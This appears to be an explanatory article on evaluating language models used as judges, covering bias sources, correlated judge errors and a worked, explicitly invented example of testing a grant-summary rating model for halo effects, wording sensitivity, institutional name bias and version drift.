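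Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, concluded that a model's biases come mainly from pretraining, whereas the results above seem to point to later training. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, and repeated each combination three times with different random seeds. They then measured 32 biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the question influences the answer. Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data. The same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained.

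The two findings are compatible. In Itzhak and colleagues' study, one measure of belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable) was near zero in both base models. After each model's original instruction training, it was −0.32 in OLMo and 0.50 in T5. Later training brought out the bias, but its direction and size seem to have depended on the base model. So a rating that appears only after later training need not have come from that training's data. The two base models also differ in architecture and size, so "pretraining" here covers more than the text they were trained on.

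A base model may also give neutral ratings because it isn't doing the rating task at all. It helps to include some easy items and to compare the two versions only if the base model rates those items sensibly.

A tester without access to a base model can instead remove words from the prompt that might trigger a trained preference. Alloula and colleagues gave their judges two altered definitions of safety, under which more than 15% of verdicts on one set of requests should have changed. The judges changed only about 5%. When the prompt defined the same categories as "1" and "2" and never mentioned safety, they changed more than twice as many. The judges could therefore apply the new definitions, but were less likely to when the prompt mentioned safety. The researchers suspect safety training is the cause, but a model also learns in pretraining what "unsafe" normally means, and this experiment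 can't show which is responsible.

### Does agreement come from shared text?

Matching ratings from different companies' models don't by themselves show that the models absorbed them from the same web pages. Ten models may all rate "table" as more concrete than "freedom" because tables are more concrete. The 32.1% of variance that Kriegmair and Wulff's models share includes their agreement on ratings that are correct.

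Shared *errors* are better evidence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two answers and correlated their mistakes. On the RewardBench benchmark, the mistakes of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 correlated at 0.56, although the models come from three different companies.

Shared web text is probably not the main cause of the pattern. Developers of open models also train on large amounts of web text, yet the mistakes of leading models and small open models correlated at only 0.07. Shared text should also make two judges built on the same open model especially alike, even with different prompt formats. On RewardBench, such judges were slightly less alike than judges built on different models, though they were more alike on another dataset. Preference training did not explain the pattern either. When the researchers trained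 three open models with reinforcement learning, the correlation between the judges' mistakes fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153.

Wrong labels could explain a good deal. If two accurate judges were each wrong on 4% of pairs, independently, and 4% of the benchmark's labels were wrong, their measured mistakes would correlate at 0.46, even though their real mistakes were independent. This is because both judges would usually disagree with a wrong label, and each disagreement would count as a mistake. With the same share of wrong labels, the measured mistakes of two weaker judges, each wrong on 34% of pairs, would correlate at only 0.02, and those of a weak judge and an accurate one at 0.09. These differences resemble the real gap between leading and open models, though wrong labels don't account for the correlation of 0.20 among the open ones.

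On a second benchmark, about safety, the three leading models agreed with the labels only 71% of the time, and their mistakes correlated at 0.60. That is too many mistakes for labelling errors to explain. The models probably share a view of safety that differs from the annotators', but that view could come from pretraining, later training or similar company policies. Hossain and colleagues say their experiment does not identify the cause.

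Some evidence suggests that shared origins lead models to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, were more likely to give the same wrong answer. But so were more accurate models, and the paper acknowledges that some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* adds that judges may also agree because they all apply a rubric too literally, or all lack an unwritten convention that the human raters knew. Any of these reasons could explain why the school-lesson judges agreed more with one another than with the experts.

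Training the same model on different collections of text would be a direct test. Itzhak and colleagues rejected this as too expensive, and Chan and colleagues could do it only with models thousands of times smaller than the largest ones.

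## A complete test from design to decision

A research foundation wants a language model to rate one-page grant summaries from 1 to 10 on novelty, feasibility, clarity and public benefit. The top 30% will go to outside reviewers. In a trial run, the same few summaries ranked highest on all four criteria, and the team suspects that one general impression of each summary drives all its ratings. To find out, the team tests the model on 60 summaries from past rounds. The foundation, its summaries and its results are invented, but findings credited to a named study are real.

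### Choosing summaries that should change places

Sixty typical summaries would make a weak test, because many would deserve similar scores on several criteria. The programme staff therefore pick 24 contrast summaries, four for each of the six possible pairs of criteria. Two of the four should score high on the first criterion and low on the second, and the other two should do the reverse. For novelty and public benefit, one summary proposes a large rural trial of a cheap, familiar blood-pressure drug, and another proposes a new way to classify knots in higher dimensions. The drug trial should score higher than the knot proposal on public benefit and lower on novelty.

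Another 12 summaries are controls. Six are strong on everything and six are weak on everything, so their ranking should not change with the criterion. The last 24 are a random sample of ordinary summaries, to show how the judge behaves on a normal batch. A team short of time can leave these out.

### Writing down the permitted change

Before collecting any ratings, the team writes down which ones should change and by how much.

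| Comparison | Expected result | Limit for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast summaries, two criteria | Ratings differ, places change | At least half the human gap, and 3 of 4 pairs trade places |
| Controls | Strong stay above weak | No exceptions |
| New wording, same meaning | No change | At most 0.5 points more than between repeats |
| Clarity reversed | Order reverses | Correlation of −0.7 or lower |
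| Invented institution, novelty | No change | At most 0.3 points |
| Invented institution, feasibility | Some change | At most 1 point |

The gap is a contrast summary's rating on the criterion where it should score higher, minus its rating on the other criterion. If the judge marks one criterion generously, two of the four gaps widen and two narrow by the same amount, so the average gap doesn't change. A pair trades places when, as expected, one summary scores higher on the first criterion and the other scores higher on the second. This would happen about a quarter of the time with random ratings and never with a perfectly consistent halo.

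The team needs both measures because judges can keep their scores within a narrow range. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), Thelwall, Pride and colleagues had six open models score 2,267 UK applications from 1 to 6. The averaged scores of the best model, Gemma 3 27B, had a standard deviation of about 0.3, compared with more than 0.8 for the reviewers' averages. A judge like this could rank every summary correctly and still produce small gaps.

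No study establishes the right limits. A foundation that only ranks summaries could rely on the traded places, while one with a fixed pass mark also needs gaps of roughly the right size. If the team sets the limits early, it can't decide afterwards that a failure was close enough. The panel and the judge must also rate the same summaries, because early limits don't fix an unfair comparison like Sunkavalli's first one, in which judges and people had rated different essays.

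The plan should also cover missing ratings. In Zhu's study, 30 of 210 replies were unreadable, including every reply for two questions. The judge's error rate was 4.7% without these replies and would have been 18.3% if they had all counted as wrong. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions to answer in the rest of the record, including whether the criteria changed after tuning and what made the tuning stop.

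### Wordings, repeats and separate calls

The team writes three versions of each criterion and runs each version five times on every summary:

$$60 \text{ summaries} \times 4 \text{ criteria} \times 3 \text{ wordings} \times 5 \text{ repeats} = 3{,}600 \text{ ratings}$$

Three wordings are enough to notice a large effect of phrasing but, as Zhu's simulations showed, too few to measure it precisely.

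Only the phrasing of the criterion should differ between versions. Messing describes, for example, a multiple-choice test of models in which one of five prompts left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies were cut off. Messing excluded that prompt, and the remaining wordings accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. Had Messing kept it and marked the cut-off replies wrong, the share would have been 70%.

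Each call asks for one criterion. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a verdict on one criterion can change depending on the other criteria in the same call, even when the text stays the same. Asking for all four criteria at once would need only 900 calls, and it is the right choice if the foundation will use the judge that way, because the test should match the planned use.

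Full applications may need splitting as well. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) found that when proposals were reviewed section by section, the share of score variance that reflected real differences between proposal versions rose from 0.14 to 0.50. The study used only six proposals and one reviewing model. A one-page summary is probably too short to benefit from splitting.

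### The human panel

Five people rate the 24 contrast summaries and the 12 controls on all four criteria, for a total of 720 ratings. They don't know which summaries are controls. They had no part in choosing the summaries, because a summary chosen for its extreme ratings tends to get less extreme ratings from other people.

One rater per summary would not be enough. In the UK data, individual reviewers' scores correlated with one another at only 0.24. If $r$ is the correlation between two raters, the reliability of an average over $k$ raters is

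$$\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.24$, this is 0.49 for three raters and 0.61 for five. Those reviewers scored each application as a whole, so agreement on a single criterion may be higher or lower. *InnoEval* (2026), which tests a system for judging research ideas, also used five experts, who scored 60 ideas on clarity, novelty, feasibility and two other qualities.

The panel's average gap is much more reliable than its gap for any one summary. If each rating is typically off by 1.5 points, independently of the others, the panel's gap for one summary will typically be off by about 0.95 points, but its average gap over 24 summaries will be off by only about 0.2.

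### The reversal and the names

The team reverses clarity because it is the criterion most likely to fail. Thorne and colleagues damaged real proposals in 42 ways and checked whether a model's reviews identified the damage. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reviews scored 0.41 for identifying a mismatch with the funding call and 0.06 for identifying damage to clarity. None identified the removal of acronym explanations. Thorne and colleagues suggest that models infer the missing meaning from context instead of reporting the gap. However, these were general reviews, and asking directly about clarity might work better.

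The model rates how easy each summary would be for an educated outsider to follow under the original prompt, and how hard it would be under the reversed prompt. The reversed prompt has only one wording, and the model answers it five times for each of the 60 summaries, which gives 300 ratings.

For the name test, the team replaces each applicant's institution with an invented one and collects 600 new ratings for novelty and feasibility, again with one wording and five repeats. Feasibility ratings may change, since a well-equipped laboratory is a fair reason to expect a project to succeed, but the institution should not affect novelty ratings. Half the original summaries name a famous institution, and the team measures how much their lead in ratings over the other half shrinks after the names are replaced.

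### What it costs and what to cut

The test needs 4,500 model ratings, which would cost about $1 at the price Messing paid for short calls. A stronger judge that reasons before answering might cost a hundred times as much. The panel would cost even more, because 720 ratings at two minutes each take 24 hours, which comes to £600 at the £25 an hour that Thorne and colleagues paid.

Repeats are the first thing to cut. For a safety benchmark, Messing projected that using three wordings and three judges with no repeats would reduce the standard error of the overall score by 49%, at nine times the cost of one call per item. Five wordings and eight repeats would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. The foundation still needs at least two repeats to tell a wording effect from chance. If single ratings vary by about 0.6 points from run to run, cutting repeats from five to two raises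 the chance error in the judge's average gap from about 0.04 to 0.07 points.

A small version of the main test could use the 36 contrast and control summaries with three wordings and two repeats, for 864 ratings. Three people rating only the contrast summaries would need about 10 hours. This version can detect a strong halo, but it can't show how the judge treats ordinary summaries.

### Reading the results

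Here are the invented gaps, in points, for the contrast summaries.

| Criteria | Panel's gap | Judge's gap | Ratio | Traded places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty and feasibility | 4.4 | 3.3 | 0.75 | 4 of 4 |
| Novelty and public benefit | 3.8 | 2.6 | 0.68 | 4 of 4 |
| Feasibility and public benefit | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.69 | 3 of 4 |
| Clarity and novelty | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity and feasibility | 3.6 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 of 4 |
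| Clarity and public benefit | 4.3 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 1 of 4 |

The judge separates novelty, feasibility and public benefit reasonably well, but its clarity ratings barely differ from the others. A team that calculated only the average over all six rows would miss this. The judge's average gap is 1.9 points and the panel's is 4.0, a ratio of 0.48, which would suggest that the judge narrowly fails on everything. Each row depends on only four summaries, so the contrast between the top three rows and the bottom three is more reliable than any single ratio.

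The correlations support the same conclusion. On the 36 summaries that the panel rated, the judge's clarity ratings correlate with its other ratings at 0.88 on average, compared with 0.45 for the panel. The other three criteria correlate at 0.52 for the judge and 0.47 for the panel. With 36 summaries, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.45 runs from about 0.14 to 0.68, so the difference between 0.52 and 0.47 could easily be chance.

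Without the panel, the correlation of 0.52 might have looked like halo, though it would be unremarkable in real grant review. *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes*, a study of applications to the US National Institutes of Health, found correlations between 0.55 and 0.75 among reviewers' scores for five criteria. Halo may also have affected those reviewers' scores.

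The clarity ratings pass the reversal test. The "hard to follow" ratings correlate with the original clarity ratings at −0.88, so the judge applied the reversed scale in the right direction. But a judge that rates from a general impression would also pass.

To settle the question, the team takes the six strong controls and writes two damaged versions of each. One keeps the same plan but has tangled sentences and unexplained acronyms. The other is as readable as the original but promises three years of work in six months. With four criteria and five repeats, this requires 240 more ratings. The judge's clarity score falls by 0.3 points for the tangled version and by 1.6 for the impossible timetable, which shows that it mostly rates the project rather than the clarity of the writing.

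The wordings reveal a different fault. This table shows the average difference between two ratings of the same summary, in points.

| | Novelty | Feasibility | Clarity | Public benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Different wordings | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Public benefit ratings vary by 0.9 points more between wordings than between repeats, which exceeds the limit. Most of this extra variation comes from one version, in which the team asked about "value to the country" without noticing that this changed the meaning. The judge then rated the summaries partly on economic growth, which is a fair reading of that phrase.

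Names affect the ratings on both criteria. On novelty, summaries from famous institutions lead the rest by 1.1 points with real names and by 0.4 with invented ones. That change of 0.7 is well over the limit of 0.3, and chance variation between runs would rarely produce a change of more than 0.2. On feasibility, the lead shrinks by 0.8 points, which is within the limit. All the controls keep their ranks.

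### What each pattern suggests

Other judges would produce other patterns, and most of them have more than one explanation.

| Pattern | Likely explanations | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| High item effect, correlations like people's | The items deserve similar scores, or people and judge share a halo | Damage one quality at a time |
| High item effect, reversal fails | The judge keeps to its first impression, or can't apply the reversed wording | State the original criterion with a negation |
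| Reversal works, few places traded | General impression, or the judge and panel define the criterion differently | Damage that quality, then a different one |
| Ratings move with wording but not with meaning | Sensitivity to phrasing, or wordings that differ in meaning | Ask people whether the wordings mean the same |
| Ratings change only when names are masked | Reputation, or the loss of useful information | Swap in other real names and compare a criterion where the name is relevant |
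| Places traded, but small gaps | The judge bunches its scores | Divide each gap by the spread of the judge's scores |
| Controls change places too | Noise, or a judge that reacts to any new prompt | Repeat the identical prompt |

### What to do after a failure

The feasibility ratings pass, so the foundation can use them as they are. For novelty, the team checks that the judge can't guess the institution from the rest of the summary, then masks the name. It leaves the name in the feasibility prompt.

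Public benefit needs a better definition. The team drops "value to the country", states who should benefit, and writes a new third version. To rate clarity, it replaces the general question with specific ones, such as whether the summary explains every acronym and describes what the researchers will do. It helps to find where a judge goes wrong before rewriting anything. In Zhu's study, five of 130 checklist lines produced 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so rewriting those lines could have removed many of the errors.

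A rewritten criterion needs to be tested again on new summaries. If the team tries ten versions on the same contrast summaries and keeps the best, that version may work well only on those summaries. In the invented case, the new clarity prompt raises the ratio from 0.23 to 0.41 on fresh contrast summaries, which is still below the minimum of 0.5 that the team set at the start.

The team keeps the judge for the three criteria that pass and has staff rate clarity, which takes a person about two minutes per summary. Trying another judge would mean repeating the whole test, because a new judge may do well on clarity but worse on novelty.

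If no criterion had passed, the foundation could have averaged the four ratings and reported the result as a general impression. It would then have needed to check that impression against people's overall judgements, because the match may be poor. Thelwall and colleagues calculate that choosing the better of two applications by Gemma 3 27B's score would agree with the reviewers' averages 57% to 61% of the time. They suggest uses such as picking out the weakest applications for early rejection, with people keeping responsibility for important decisions.

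People should also keep checking some ratings on the criteria that pass. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) offers a risk score for choosing which ones. The score is higher when a panel of judges is divided, when a judge's confidence doesn't fit the other judges' responses, and when verdicts change with the prompt. On a set of chatbot comparisons, the panel's majority was wrong 34% of the time overall and 20% of the time in the half with the lowest risk scores. Because 20% is still high, the foundation should check some low-risk summaries too.

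### Retesting when the model is updated

A passing result applies to one version of one model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) had successive versions of three open models score the same machine-learning proposals with the same prompts, then compared the top 30% chosen by each version.

| Update | Average change in scores | Top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient by 0.33 standard deviations | 37% |
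| Gemma 3 to 4 | Stricter by 0.11, possibly chance | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | More lenient by 0.45 | 59% |

Part of this turnover is noise, since running the same Qwen version twice changed 24% to 29% of its list. In a separate comparison that allowed for noise, the updates accounted for 12, 35 and 14 percentage points of the turnover.

The average change in score hides the worst problems. Gemma 4 was much stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so these changes largely cancelled out in the average. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each proposal. Paraphrasing the prompt restored some of the spread in its scores. On code review, the model could still tell good work from bad.

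Zhang and Yang recommend against using the new version if most scores fall on one number. If the ranking has changed by more than it would in a repeat run, they recommend scoring everything again. If only the general level of the scores has moved, they recommend adjusting the scores or the pass mark. They estimate that about 24 well-chosen test proposals are enough for a judge that works normally, and describe a check of about 200 calls.

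A small check can still understate a shift. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge, the two versions made different accept-or-reject decisions on 12.5% of the 48 test proposals but on 32.7% of a larger set of 220. Adjusting the old scores using the test proposals reduced the second figure to 19.1%. Zhang and Yang treat this update and Qwen's mainly as shifts in level. But in both updates, the two versions' rankings agreed less than repeat runs of either version did, and their own rule in that case is to score everything again. Rescoring a few hundred summaries costs a foundation little, so it should rescore after every update and never mix two versions in one funding round.

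Zhang and Yang measured one overall score per proposal, so their check would not detect a new version that no longer separates novelty from feasibility. The foundation should therefore repeat the small version of its own test, with 864 ratings. The repeat needs all three wordings because, as with Mistral, an update can break one prompt and leave a paraphrase partly working. The panel's ratings, the most expensive part of the test, can be reused as long as the criteria keep their meaning.

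Some model updates come without notice. In *SoK*, a review of how to grade law exams, Nagl (2026) recommends using a fixed version of the judge. Nagl also describes how exam boards mix scripts with known scores into an examiner's pile to detect a change in severity. The foundation can include its 12 controls in every round for the same purpose. Running an open model on its own computers would let the foundation avoid unannounced updates. It would also keep applicants' unpublished ideas private, which was a condition of Thelwall and colleagues' access to the UK applications.
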